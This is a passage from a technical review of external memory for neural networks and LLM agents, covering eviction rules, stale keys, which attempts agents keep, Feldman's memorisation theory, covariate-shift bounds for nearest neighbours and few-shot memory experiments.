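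When a table in *Neural Episodic Control* is full, the agent overwrites the entry that has gone longest without being among the 50 nearest neighbours of any query. Two simpler rules don't depend on which entries are read. One, first-in-first-out, deletes the oldest entry. The other stores nothing new once the memory is full. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), a coding agent using this last rule stopped storing its attempts at around the fourth of 22 tasks.

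| Rule | How long an unread entry lasts in a memory of M entries |
|---|---|
| Differentiable neural computer | Until the episode ends, unless the controller overwrites it |
| Santoro and colleagues | Until its faded usage is the lowest |
| Kaiser and colleagues | At most about M wrong answers from the memory |
| *Neural Episodic Control* | At most M new entries |
| First-in-first-out | Exactly M new entries |
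| Refusing new entries | For good, if it arrived before the memory filled up |

### One rare entry under two rules

Suppose a full memory holds 1,000 entries. At step 0, the system writes one of them for a rare case that next comes up at step 5,000. Common cases keep refreshing 800 of the other entries, and the remaining 199 go unread.

Under the rule of Kaiser and colleagues, the memory loses an entry only when its nearest stored answer is wrong. If that happens on 5% of steps, it loses one entry every 20 steps on average. It loses the 199 unread entries first because they are older, then loses the rare entry at the 200th mistake, around step 4,000. If the memory is wrong on only 3% of steps, the 200th mistake comes at about step 6,700. The rare entry is then still there at step 5,000, where it gives the right answer, merges with the new example and has its age reset to 0. Whether a rare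 entry survives can therefore depend on how often the memory is wrong on other examples.

The agent in *Neural Episodic Control* adds an entry at almost every step, unless the new key exactly matches an existing one. With 1,000 slots, the rare entry could be removed as early as step 200 and would be gone by step 1,000, unless it turned up among the 50 nearest neighbours of some other query. An entry whose key often appears at the edge of common searches will survive, even if it contributes nothing to them, while one whose key is far from all the others probably won't. The agent's real tables are 500 times larger, so entries can last much longer, but the same rule applies. An entry that no query reaches never lasts longer under this rule than under first-in-first-out.

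### Stale keys

An entry can also become hard to find while it is still in the memory. The encoder, the network that turns an input into a key, often keeps training after the system writes the entry. The same input then produces a vector that differs from the stored key, which came from the old version of the encoder.

*Neural Episodic Control* weights the 50 nearest entries by inverse distance, so an entry can lose most of its weight if the encoder changes after it was stored. Suppose a rare screen returns, its own entry is one of the 50 neighbours, and the other 49 all lie at a distance of 1. The entry gets 95% of the weight if the encoder hasn't changed, 65% if the encoder has moved the screen's vector by 0.1, and about 8% if it has moved it by 0.5. In the last case the estimate is mostly an average over other situations, even though the search found the right entry.

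That agent trains its encoder and stored keys slowly, which limits the damage. But a key receives a gradient only when a training query retrieves it, so rarely read keys get the fewest corrections. In the memory of Kaiser and colleagues, a merge moves the old key halfway to the current encoding, but only when the case recurs. Rare entries are therefore the last to be corrected in both systems. This is deduced from the update rules, not from a measured loss of accuracy.

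The direct way to fix stale keys is to recompute all the keys with the current encoder, which requires the original inputs. A bank of text transcripts still has them. *Neural Episodic Control* keeps only the last 100,000 states for training, far fewer than its tables hold, so it cannot recompute them all. A datastore built from a frozen language model has no stale keys until someone trains the model further.

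A memory's value can become outdated, as well as its key. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten transcripts of successful household chores for each of 134 ALFWorld tasks, but the commands in the transcripts used an outdated format. A 14-billion-parameter model solved 72.4% of the tasks without the transcripts and 20.1% with them. Cutting the transcripts to about an eighth of their length raised this only to 23.1%. Rewriting the outdated commands, which affected 19 of 877 lines, raised it to 82.1%. Every transcript recorded a success and the search ranked them as relevant, so deleting memories based on either past success or similarity would not have caught the problem.

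### Which attempts an agent should keep

An agent that stores its own attempts also stores its mistakes. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this with three agents, one that writes code to answer questions about patient records, one that plans a car's path and one that identifies attacks on a network. Each agent used the language model GPT-4o-mini and started with 100 to 180 stored examples. It then worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks, retrieving one to four past attempts for each task.

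The researchers varied which attempts entered the memory. One version added none, one kept all of them, one kept those that a language model judged successful, and one kept those that matched the correct answer, as a stand-in for human checking. They then added deletion rules to the selective versions. The periodic rule deletes a record that the agent has rarely retrieved over the last 200 or 300 tasks. The history rule deletes a record after about five retrievals if the tasks that used it went badly on average. The table gives the success rate, with the final number of records in brackets.

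| What the memory keeps | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting examples only | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Every attempt | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Attempts a model approves | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Correct attempts | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| Correct attempts, periodic rule | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
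| Correct attempts, history rule | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| Correct attempts, both rules | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

Agents that stored every attempt did worse than agents that added nothing to memory, because they imitated what they retrieved. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the new output resembled the stored output, including its errors, and the agent then saved that output as a new example. To isolate this effect, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the same retrieved records but replaced each stored path with the correct one. The gap between the two versions widened over time when the agent kept every attempt or relied on the model's judgement of which to keep, but closed when the agent stored only correct attempts.

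The results of deletion depended just as much on the judge that scored the records. When the judge was a language model, the history rule lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%. The best results in the table relied on correct answers that a deployed agent would usually lack.

Of the two deletion rules, the periodic rule is more likely to delete records of rare cases. On patient records, it removes anything the agent hasn't retrieved in 200 tasks. If one type of question comes up once in 500 tasks and no other question retrieves its record, the record has about a 67% chance of going unretrieved for a given 200 tasks. The history rule can delete a record only after the agent has retrieved it several times, so it keeps rare ones. The periodic rule cut the patient-record memory from 1,012 records to 302 without lowering the average score, but Xiong and colleagues don't split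 their scores by rarity, so a loss on a few rare questions would not show.

They also sorted the tasks into three clusters and ran the clusters one after another. The patient-record agent did better with both deletion rules than with the history rule alone, but it never went back to an earlier cluster, so forgetting old records did it no harm. Whether old topics return can change which rule works best. *Cooperative Memory Paging with Keyword Bookmarks for Long-Horizon LLM Conversations* (2026) compares rules for dropping parts of a long conversation. First-in-first-out was the best practical rule on synthetic conversations that moved steadily from topic to topic, with 73.4% accuracy against 68.6% for discarding the least recently used part. On LoCoMo, a set of conversations that come back to earlier subjects, it was the worst, with 41.7% against 52.8%. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM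 Cache Use?* (2026) also found first-in-first-out worse than least-recently-used for stored answers to repeated questions, but cites an earlier study of agents' memories that found the reverse.

Reddy (2026), in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, tested rules for deleting memories on held-out tasks. An agent stored its attempts at 100 ALFWorld chores, then tried 50 others without storing those attempts.

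| Memory | Held-out chores solved |
|---|---|
| None | 39 of 50 |
| All 100 attempts | 47 of 50 |
| 50 attempts, first-in-first-out | 48 of 50 |
| 50 attempts, learned scoring rule | 49 of 50 |

The learned rule scores each attempt on features such as its success, age and similarity to other attempts. Having a memory clearly helped, but the differences between the rules could easily be due to chance. The held-out chores came from the same distribution as the stored ones, and the agent already solved so many that one rule had little room to beat another. The rules did differ when Reddy added three fake failed attempts after each real one. The share of useful records among the five retrieved fell from 15.8% to 3.8% under first-in-first-out but stayed near 17% under the learned rule. Even then, the agent solved 94 of 100 chores under first-in-first-out and 97 under the learned rule. Few studies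 of deletion test rare cases directly.

### Rewriting many experiences into one

An agent can consolidate past attempts instead of deleting them, by having a language model condense them into general lessons and revise those lessons as new attempts arrive. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this on 19 ARC-AGI problems, puzzles about coloured grids, that GPT-5.4 solved every time without a memory. They gave the model the correct solutions and had it write lessons from them. When it wrote the lessons in one pass over all 19 problems, it still solved every one. When it revised the lessons after each problem, its accuracy on the same 19 fell to about 53% by the tenth round. Since the solutions were all correct, the drop must have come from revising the lessons.

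Performance on unseen tasks also fell as memory grew. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent with lessons from 8 past attempts succeeded on 64% of 50 held-out episodes. With lessons from 128 attempts it succeeded on 20%, the same as with no memory. An agent that stored raw transcripts instead kept its performance as its memory grew. Stronger models declined too. An agent running on GPT-5.5 with full control over its own memory rose from 78% to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps.

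Zhang and colleagues traced the losses to three kinds of error: the model grouped attempts that didn't belong together, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, and fitted lessons too closely to a run of similar tasks. Any of these could harm a rare case. For example, the model may group a lone heating chore with cleaning chores and leave out of the lesson the one step that made heating different. Agents that could choose whether to keep, delete or consolidate attempts mostly kept the raw attempts, and they scored about twice as high as agents that had to consolidate every time.

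A prompt has limited room for raw attempts, however, so some designs keep both summaries and the original records. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Disuse*, describe Hippocam, an agent that replaces older parts of its history with progressively shorter summaries but stores the original messages where it can look them up. Cutting off older history instead of summarising it reduced accuracy at choosing the right software tool from 78.7% to 65.7%. It didn't reduce success on household chores, but the agent needed more steps. When the agent had the summaries but couldn't look up the originals, accuracy on questions about facts that had changed over a long text fell from 41% to 27%. Storing the originals lets the agent recover a rare episode whose details are no longer in the summary, provided that the summary still contains enough to make the agent look.

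## Theory: when storing examples should help with rare cases

Many deletion rules may remove an entry if its case has come up only once. Deleting it matters only if the case returns often enough, which can't be judged from one example. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) calculated what a learner loses by ignoring such examples.

### The cost of ignoring an example seen once

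Feldman models data as a mixture of many subpopulations. Photographs labelled "bird", for instance, include many species seen close up, in foliage or in the sky. Each subpopulation has a frequency α, its share of all the data, and its members all have the same label. The learner isn't given the frequencies, and often can't predict a subpopulation's label before seeing an example from it. It trains on n examples, then labels new ones from the same mixture. A singleton is the only training example from its subpopulation.

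A singleton may come from a subpopulation with a frequency of about 1/n, which will make up about one in n test cases, or from one so rare that it will almost certainly never return. The training data look the same either way. The best the learner can do is to estimate the average frequency of subpopulations that appear exactly once:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

The averages, written E, run over the frequencies that a subpopulation might have. Each frequency counts in proportion to α(1 − α)^(n−1), because the chance of appearing exactly once in n draws is n times that. Feldman proved that for any learning algorithm

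expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of mislabelled singletons

The last number counts singletons that the model gets wrong even though it trained on them.

If every subpopulation has a frequency of 1/n, then τ₁ is exactly 1/n. Suppose a training set has 100,000 examples, of which 20,000 are singletons from subpopulations with a frequency of about 1/100,000. Each singleton that the model mislabels adds about 0.00001 to its error, so mislabelling all 20,000 adds about 0.2, or 20 percentage points. A model that guesses among ten equally likely labels gets a tenth of them right, so its error rises by about 18 points instead.

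Feldman also worked out a case with more varied frequencies, using 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations. The frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, so the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then singletons, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and a model that doesn't fit the singletons loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy on a ten-class problem.

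Singletons are worth fitting only if some subpopulations have frequencies near 1/n. If the 20,000 singletons all came from subpopulations with a frequency of 1/n², a learner that ignored them would lose 0.0002 points. The difficulty arises when both kinds of subpopulation are present. In one of Feldman's examples, half the data come from subpopulations with a frequency of 1/n and half from subpopulations with a frequency of 1/n². Nearly three-quarters of the singletons then come from the rarer subpopulations and are not worth fitting. A learner that knew the true frequencies could ignore these and lose almost nothing. A learner that doesn't know them does best to fit everything, and loses more than 13 points if it mislabels half its training set.

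The same reasoning can justify fitting a label that may be wrong. If the observed label is more likely to be correct than any other by a margin κ, ignoring a singleton adds κτ₁ to the expected error instead of τ₁, which is smaller but still positive.

A model can sometimes fit an example without memorising it, because the rest of the data may be enough to predict its label. Feldman therefore defines the memorisation of an example as the probability that the model labels it correctly after training on the full dataset, minus the probability after training on the same data without that example.

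### Removing the memorised examples

Measuring memorisation directly would mean retraining many times without each example, which takes millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated it with far fewer runs. They trained 2,000 image classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 4,000 for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Each classifier was trained on a random 70% of the training images. For each training image, they compared the accuracy of the models that had trained on it with the accuracy of those that hadn't. They also used these models to estimate how much each training image improved accuracy on each test image.

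On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The difference is modest, and it doesn't isolate the effect of memorisation, because removing an image also removes anything else the network learned from it.

In a second, more direct test, they looked for pairs of images in which a memorised training image raised the chance of labelling a particular test image correctly by at least 0.15. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of its 10,000 test images, and 774 of those depended on just one training image. Retraining without the training images in these pairs lowered overall accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss, as Feldman's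 theory predicts, because a singleton should help with its own subpopulation and little else. They found only 35 pairs in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with much less variety.

Some of the effect comes from near-duplicates. When a training image raised accuracy on a test image by more than 0.4, the two were almost always near-copies or photographs taken together. In more than 80% of the pairs the increase was smaller, and most of those pairs looked similar but did not come from the same set of photographs.

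Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, ran the removal test on three language tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions by topic. Removing the most memorised examples hurt accuracy more than removing random ones on all three tasks. The memorised reviews were also unusual. In the 10% of negative reviews with the highest memorisation scores, about 36% of the phrases were positive, compared with 23% in negative reviews overall. Zheng and Jiang estimated memorisation with influence functions, which approximate the effect of removing an example without retraining. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a review of work on memorisation, warn that these estimates agree poorly with actual retraining in deep networks.

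Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, object that current accounts of memorisation lump together valid but unusual examples and plain errors. On Feldman's account, a learner can't tell from one example which kind it is. But an external store can postpone the decision by keeping both and deleting an entry once later cases show that it is wrong, as the history rule in Xiong and colleagues' study does.

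### Why this doesn't by itself favour an external store

Feldman's theorem concerns the labels a learner gives, so it applies whether the learner keeps them in its weights or in an external store. The networks Feldman and Zhang studied memorised a great deal without external memory.

Feldman identifies a quantity that could differ between a store and a model's weights. Fitting one example may or may not change a model's predictions for the rest of that example's subpopulation. To account for this, the theorem for realistic data multiplies τ₁ by a coupling strength λ₁, which is 1 if the model treats the whole subpopulation like the example. A nearest-neighbour rule reaches 1 when each subpopulation forms a tight cluster far from the others. Feldman proves a similar result for linear classifiers when the input has far more dimensions than there are examples, and expects deep networks to behave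 in much the same way. A store therefore has an advantage only if its keys group the right cases together better than the weights do.

A datastore that takes its keys from a network trained on the same data may get some of its accuracy on rare cases from memorisation in the network's weights. Feldman and Zhang saw a similar effect when, to save computing time, they trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze it, and retrained only a new final layer on random subsets of the images. Only 38 training images then had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The frozen layers had already placed the unusual images close to others of the same class, so the final layer could label them without having seen them.

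A store can help more when the weights fail to fit the rare examples. Feldman notes that model compression, regularisation (training methods that discourage complex solutions) and privacy protections all limit memorisation, and that this hurts rare groups most. The language models that Christoph and colleagues trained also had plenty of room for improvement on rarely mentioned facts. Language-model scores split by how often each token occurs can help show whether a store closes that gap.

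### Cases that never appeared

The theorem gives no reason to expect memorised examples to help with subpopulations missing from the training data, and a dataset with many singletons will have missed many subpopulations. The expected number of singletons is the sum of nα(1 − α)^(n−1) over all subpopulations, and the expected share of test cases from unseen subpopulations is the sum of α(1 − α)^n. For rare subpopulations, the second sum is almost exactly the first divided by n, which is the Good–Turing estimate.

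With 20,000 singletons among 100,000 examples, about 20% of test cases will come from subpopulations that never appeared in training. Fitting the singletons reduces error by 20 percentage points, but memorising cannot remove the other 20 points, which come from unseen subpopulations where the learner can only guess. Feldman's Zipf example fits this pattern. Singletons make up 17% of its examples, and the best possible learner guesses about a tenth of the unseen cases correctly, which leaves an error of about 15%.

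One exception is a new case made of familiar parts. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) studies a linear model in which each input contains a few features, some common and some so rare that they appear once in training. The correct output is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise with variance σ². Most training inputs contain at most one rare feature. Once the model has learned the weights of the common features, it can subtract their contribution from the output of an example with one rare feature. This gives the rare feature's weight, with an error equal to that example's noise.

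Zhou and colleagues prove that on a new input combining t features that each appeared once, the expected squared error is at most about σ²t, even if no two of the features ever appeared together. With σ = 0.1 and three rare features, each with a weight of 1, this bound is about 0.03. A model that ignored the rare features would have an error of about 3.

A linear model combines features automatically, but other models may not. Zhou and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the sum of three handwritten digits from their images. A network that processed each image separately and then combined the results did well on unseen combinations, while one that processed all three together did much worse. They then added characters from other alphabets, each appearing exactly once in training. The network that processed images separately could handle two such characters at once, but only if it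 had memorised them. Strong regularisation, which prevented memorisation, made it much worse.

When a task needs parts of two stored entries, a system with external memory has to combine them as well as retrieve them. A kNN-LM read-out adds up its neighbours' votes for the next token, so it cannot join half of one entry to half of another in a single prediction. An agent that reads two transcripts could take a search procedure from one and a heating step from the other, if its language model can combine them.

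### Nearest neighbours when the test cases shift

Feldman's theory assumes that training and test examples come from the same mixture, so it doesn't cover a memory filled with examples of cleaning chores and tested on heating chores. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, analysed a nearest-neighbour classifier whose stored examples come mostly from a source distribution P, while the test cases come from a target distribution Q. They assumed covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs differs between P and Q but the rule that assigns labels doesn't.

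Let η(x) be the probability that input x has label 1. The classifier finds the k stored examples X₁, …, X_k closest to x, averages their labels Y₁, …, Y_k, and predicts 1 if the average is at least one half. If η changes smoothly, so that η(x) and η(x′) differ by at most C times the distance between x and x′, the error in this average is at most

|average of (Y_i − η(X_i))| + C × average distance from x to X_i

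The first term comes from chance and shrinks as k grows. The second depends on how far away the neighbours are, so it shrinks only if the store has entries close to x.

Kpotufe and Martinet measure coverage with a transfer exponent γ. In a ball of radius r around a typical target case, the source's probability must be at least a constant times r^γ times the target's probability. If γ = 0, the source covers every part of the target at least as densely as the target does, up to a constant factor. A larger γ means the source is sparser close to target cases. If the target includes a region that the source never reaches, γ is infinite.

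Suppose the store has n_P source examples and n_Q target examples, and the target spreads evenly over d dimensions. Up to constants, the expected error above the best achievable is then

(n_P^(d₀/(d₀+γ)) + n_Q)^(−(β+1)/d₀), with d₀ = 2 + d

β is larger when fewer cases lie near the boundary between the labels. Kpotufe and Martinet proved that no method can guarantee a better rate over the same class of problems, even when given the exact input distributions of P and Q. The first term in the brackets is the number of target examples to which the source data are equivalent. The table gives this number for a million source examples in two dimensions.

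| Transfer exponent γ | Equivalent number of target examples |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 |
| Infinite | 1 |

When coverage is poor, a few hundred entries from the new task can help more than a million old ones. This supports refilling the memory with new examples, as Ferraz and colleagues do with their small sets of transcripts. The theory also allows transfer in one direction only. For example, a store that covers all household chores can help with heating, even though a store of heating chores can't help with everything else. If the source covers a three-dimensional region and the target lies on a two-dimensional surface inside it, γ is 1, but if the two are swapped, γ is infinite.

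If the source fails to cover a share ε of the target cases, Kpotufe and Martinet's bound grows by at most ε. Storing more target examples reduces this extra term, but storing more source examples doesn't. When the uncovered cases are longer than any in the store, working out the answer may also take more working memory than the network has, a limit described by formal language theory.

High dimensions weaken the guarantee even without any shift. With a million examples, β = 1 and γ = 0, the error term is about 0.001 for d = 2 and 0.28 for d = 20. Keys often have a thousand or more dimensions, but *Nearest-Neighbour Matching on Unbounded Supports and Covariate Shift Transfer* (2026) derives rates for a related estimator that depend on the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the inputs vary. If an encoder maps inputs onto a few meaningful directions, the memory therefore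 needs far fewer entries.

The transfer exponent becomes infinite, and so stops being useful, when inputs can lie arbitrarily far out. Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, replaces it with the average of p(x)^(−γ) over target cases, where p is the source density. This average is large when many test cases fall where the store has few examples, and the largest γ that keeps it finite determines how fast the error can fall. For example, if the target density falls off as e^(−x) and the source density as e^(−4x), the average is finite only for γ below 1/4. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the squared error with 10,000 source examples of a smooth function is then on the order of 0.1, compared with 0.002 if the source matched the target. Zamolodtchikov also finds cases where source and target examples together guarantee a lower error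 than either alone, which is a reason to keep old entries after adding new ones.

### When the labelling rule changes

All these guarantees assume that a nearby entry has the right answer for the new case. If the source and target follow different rules, η_P and η_Q, a third term joins the error in the neighbours' average:

average of |η_Q(X_i) − η_P(X_i)|

Adding entries brings the neighbours closer and averages out the noise, but it doesn't affect this term. Kpotufe and Martinet show that if the two rules differ by at most ε, the bound on the final error grows by 2C_β(2ε)^(β+1), where C_β is a constant that depends on how many cases lie near the boundary. With C_β = 1, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 8 percentage points. With the same constants and ε = 0.5, the bound exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing.

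The household agents that copied outdated commands from successful transcripts had this problem. Storing more examples in the old format would only have made the outdated commands easier to retrieve.

Whether a new task counts as a change of rule depends partly on what the key contains. If the key describes only the kitchen, cleaning an apple and heating an apple can share a key but require different actions, so the rule has changed. If the key also includes the goal, the two tasks have different keys and the rule stays the same, but the store doesn't cover the new task. Including the goal is safer because distance alone can't detect a changed rule, whereas a distance threshold can detect missing coverage if the encoder places the two goals far enough apart.

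### Which experiences belong in the weights

Complementary learning systems theory proposes a similar division of labour in the brain, in which the hippocampus records individual experiences quickly and the neocortex learns general structure slowly, partly by replaying those records. The transfer from one to the other is called consolidation. In *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) asked why the brain seems to consolidate only some memories.

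The model has three parts. A "teacher", representing the environment, maps each input to an output using a fixed linear rule plus noise. A "notebook", representing the hippocampus, stores each example after one presentation. A "student", representing the neocortex, is a linear network that learns by gradient descent from examples that the notebook replays. In the main simulations, the student had 100 inputs and the notebook held 100 examples.

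When the teacher had no noise, more replay always improved the student's predictions on new inputs. When the signal was four times as strong as the noise, replay helped at first, then did harm as the student began to fit the noise. When the signal was a twentieth as strong as the noise, any replay could do harm. Sun and colleagues therefore propose that consolidation should stop when it no longer improves predictions on new cases, leaving the unpredictable details in the notebook.

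A designer could apply this rule to an agent that rewrites its attempts into lessons. Sun and colleagues simulated a version that sets aside 10% to 20% of the stored examples, never trains on them, and stops when the error on them starts to rise. Similarly, the agent would stop rewriting when success on held-back attempts begins to fall.

A relationship can be predictable without being common or logical. For example, the link between Paris and France's capital is arbitrary but reliable, so the student should learn it. If a girl's father happens to wear a shirt the same colour as the strawberries they are eating, the match predicts nothing and should be stored only in the record of that day.

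Reading directly from the notebook worked well for recalling stored examples but poorly for new ones. Sun and colleagues point out that reading this way is nearest-neighbour regression, and that in high dimensions a new input is almost always far from every stored one. The student and notebook together generalised better than either alone, especially with a moderate number of examples. The notebook helped by letting the student train on the same examples repeatedly. A smaller study, *A neural network model of complementary learning systems* (Jain and Lindsey, 2018), trained a network that could also read past observations from a store. The store helped in early learning and in transfer, and the network relied on it less as training went on.

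Sun and colleagues advise against fitting noise, whereas Feldman advises fitting even doubtful labels, because their models differ in how far a memorised example affects other predictions. In Feldman's model, fitting a singleton changes predictions only for its own subpopulation. In Sun and colleagues' linear student, every example changes the same 100 weights, so fitting the noise in one example makes other predictions worse. This difference is a stronger theoretical argument for an external store than Feldman's theorem alone, because a store can keep an exception without changing the answers to other cases, as long as the system retrieves it only when it applies.

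The theory predicts that people with hippocampal damage will lose unpredictable memories, whether old or recent, but keep older memories of predictable relationships, which the neocortex has had time to learn. Studies of amnesia have found both patterns. Sun and colleagues caution that this comparison is inconclusive, because nobody has a reliable way to measure how predictable a real experience is.

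One way to test whether the same model applies to artificial networks that train on replayed experience is to empty the store after training. If it does, performance should fall sharply on stored cases that the weights couldn't predict, but much less on new ones, because the knowledge that generalises will already be in the weights.

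## Laboratory tests with new classes, symbols and lengths

The theory does not establish what networks learn to do with a memory in practice, so researchers have built tests that deliberately differ from the training data. Some use image classes that were absent from training, some apply a rule to symbols withheld from training, and some use inputs longer than any in training.

Most of these experiments date from 2016 to 2022 and used small networks trained from scratch, so their scores are not a guide to what current systems can do. Work on memory has since moved largely to language models and agents. The older experiments are still worth studying because the researchers knew exactly what the training data and the memory contained, which is rarely possible with a large language model.

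### Characters the network has never seen

Santoro and colleagues used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. They trained their network on 1,200 characters and tested it on the other 423. In each episode, the network saw 50 drawings of five characters and had to guess each drawing's label before seeing the right answer. After 100,000 training episodes the researchers froze the weights, so any improvement within a test episode had to come from what the network had stored during that episode.

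The table gives the percentage of correct labels on a character's first appearance in an episode, its second, and so on. The LSTM is a recurrent network that carries a fixed-size internal state from step to step but has no external memory. The feedforward network carries no state between steps.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with external memory | 36.4 | 82.8 | 91.0 | 94.9 | 98.1 |
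| LSTM | 24.4 | 49.5 | 55.3 | 63.6 | 62.5 |
| Feedforward network | 24.4 | 19.6 | 21.1 | 22.8 | 19.5 |
| Human volunteers | 34.5 | 57.3 | 70.1 | 81.4 | 92.4 |

The memory network labelled 36.4% of drawings correctly the first time it saw their class, compared with 20% for random guessing. When a new drawing matched nothing in the memory well, the network was less likely to choose the labels already stored there, which left fewer to guess from. The volunteers described a similar strategy. The network had learned to use how poor a match was, information that a kNN-LM loses when it normalises its read-out.

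In a harder version, each episode had up to fifteen characters, and the labels were random five-letter strings.

| Method, fifteen characters | 2nd | 10th |
|---|---|---|
| External memory, Santoro's access rule | 62.6 | 95.3 |
| External memory, original Neural Turing Machine access | 35.4 | 88.4 |
| Nearest neighbour on learned image features | 32.7 | 60.0 |
| External memory, feedforward controller | 12.8 | 43.4 |
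| LSTM | 2.2 | 12.7 |

The nearest-neighbour method stored every example it had seen and used features from a network trained on three times as much augmented data, yet it did much worse than the best memory network. Storing every example was not enough, because the keys also had to suit the task. A controller with no internal state did badly even with the same memory, perhaps because each label arrives one step after its image, so the controller has to find the image again before it can attach the label.

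All the networks were trained for 100,000 episodes. Santoro and colleagues saw that their network was still improving at that point, and the LSTM might have narrowed the gap with more training. Part of the gap could therefore reflect learning speed rather than final performance.

The approach also worked with more characters than it had been trained on. A model trained with up to 25 characters per episode lost accuracy gradually as the number in test episodes rose to 100. Rae and colleagues' sparse memory, which reads only a few rows at a time, made markedly fewer errors at 100 characters than dense memories did.

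Santoro and colleagues wiped the memory between these episodes. Leaving old entries in place slowed learning with five characters per episode but did little harm with ten characters in episodes of 75 steps. *Neural Stored-program Memory* (2019) repeats the experiment with and without wiping, using a design with more flexible memory controls. Without wiping, the new design beat Santoro's network by 10–20%. The paper describes this condition as requiring fast forgetting of earlier episodes.

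### A memory that lasts through training

Kaiser and colleagues never reset their network's memory, so it could in principle carry experience forward. They also began with Omniglot, in a version where the network sees one drawing of each new character and must then recognise another drawing of it. Their network scored 98.4% with five characters to choose from and 95.0% with twenty. Matching Networks, an earlier method that compares a new image with a handful of labelled ones, scored 98.1% and 93.8%. Kaiser and colleagues note that the dataset is too small to benefit from a lasting memory, so this comparison is weak evidence of whether such a memory helps.

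They then designed a synthetic task that does need a lasting memory. Each input is a string of As and Bs containing seven digits that encode a number up to 16,000 in base 4. The network has to copy the letters and replace the number with another, using a random table that stays fixed through training and testing. No rule connects the two numbers, so the network can only know answers it has seen.

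With 40,000 training examples, each number came up about 2.5 times on average. If the examples covered the numbers evenly at random, about 8% of the numbers never appeared in training, and the highest expected score was about 92%.

| Model | Strings fully correct |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, comparing strings symbol by symbol | 0.1% |
| Sequence model with attention | 0.9% |
| Sequence model with attention, plus memory | 35.2% |
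| Extended Neural GPU, a convolutional sequence model | 12.2% |
| Extended Neural GPU, plus memory | 71.3% |

The sequence model without a memory could reproduce its whole training set but got almost nothing right on the test, because it had not learned that only the seven digits matter. The nearest-neighbour search failed for the same reason, since it tends to pick a training string with similar letters around a different number. The memory networks did better because training pushed their keys towards the digits and away from the letters.

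The Extended Neural GPU's small size weakens the comparison. Kaiser and colleagues say that it limited how many pairs the network could memorise, whereas the external memory had room for half a million entries. A larger network without a memory might have closed some of the gap.

In a more realistic test, adding the memory to Google's English–German translation system hardly changed its average BLEU score, which was 23.29 with the memory and 23.25 without. When the system then stored the correct translations of the even-numbered lines of the test set, with no change to its weights, its score on the odd-numbered lines rose from 23.16 to 23.60. Neighbouring lines came from the same paragraphs, so they often shared names and topics. The gain came from refilling the memory with this closely related text, while the experience stored during training had added almost nothing to the average.

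The evidence on rare words is an example rather than a score. The system with a memory translated "Dostoevsky" as "Dostojewski", the German spelling, while the system without one kept the English spelling. Kaiser and colleagues acknowledge that standard metrics aren't designed to show such improvements and call for better ones.

### Images of rare classes

Photographs of plants, animals and places usually have a long-tailed distribution, with many examples of a few classes and only a handful of most others. *Retrieval Augmented Classification for Long-Tail Visual Recognition* (Long, Yin and colleagues, 2022) describes an image classifier with two parallel branches. One is an ordinary image encoder, and the other searches a memory of previously encoded images, each with a short associated text. The classifier then fuses their outputs.

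The memory held only the training data, so the retrieval branch added no extra photographs. The system still improved on the best previous results by 14.5% on Places365-LT, a long-tailed set of scenes, and by 6.7% on iNaturalist-2018, a long-tailed set of species.

The two branches specialised without being explicitly trained to. The retrieval branch became highly accurate on rare classes, which let the image encoder focus on common classes and improve its accuracy on them. The average gain therefore includes a direct benefit for rare classes and an indirect one for common classes. This resembles the division of labour in complementary learning systems theory.

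The published gains are over earlier methods, not over the same system without its memory. Long and colleagues also present retrieval as a way to use a large pretrained model without fine-tuning it, so some of the improvement may come from that model's features. Measuring what retrieval adds would require a baseline with the same pretrained features but no retrieval.

### New symbols under a familiar rule

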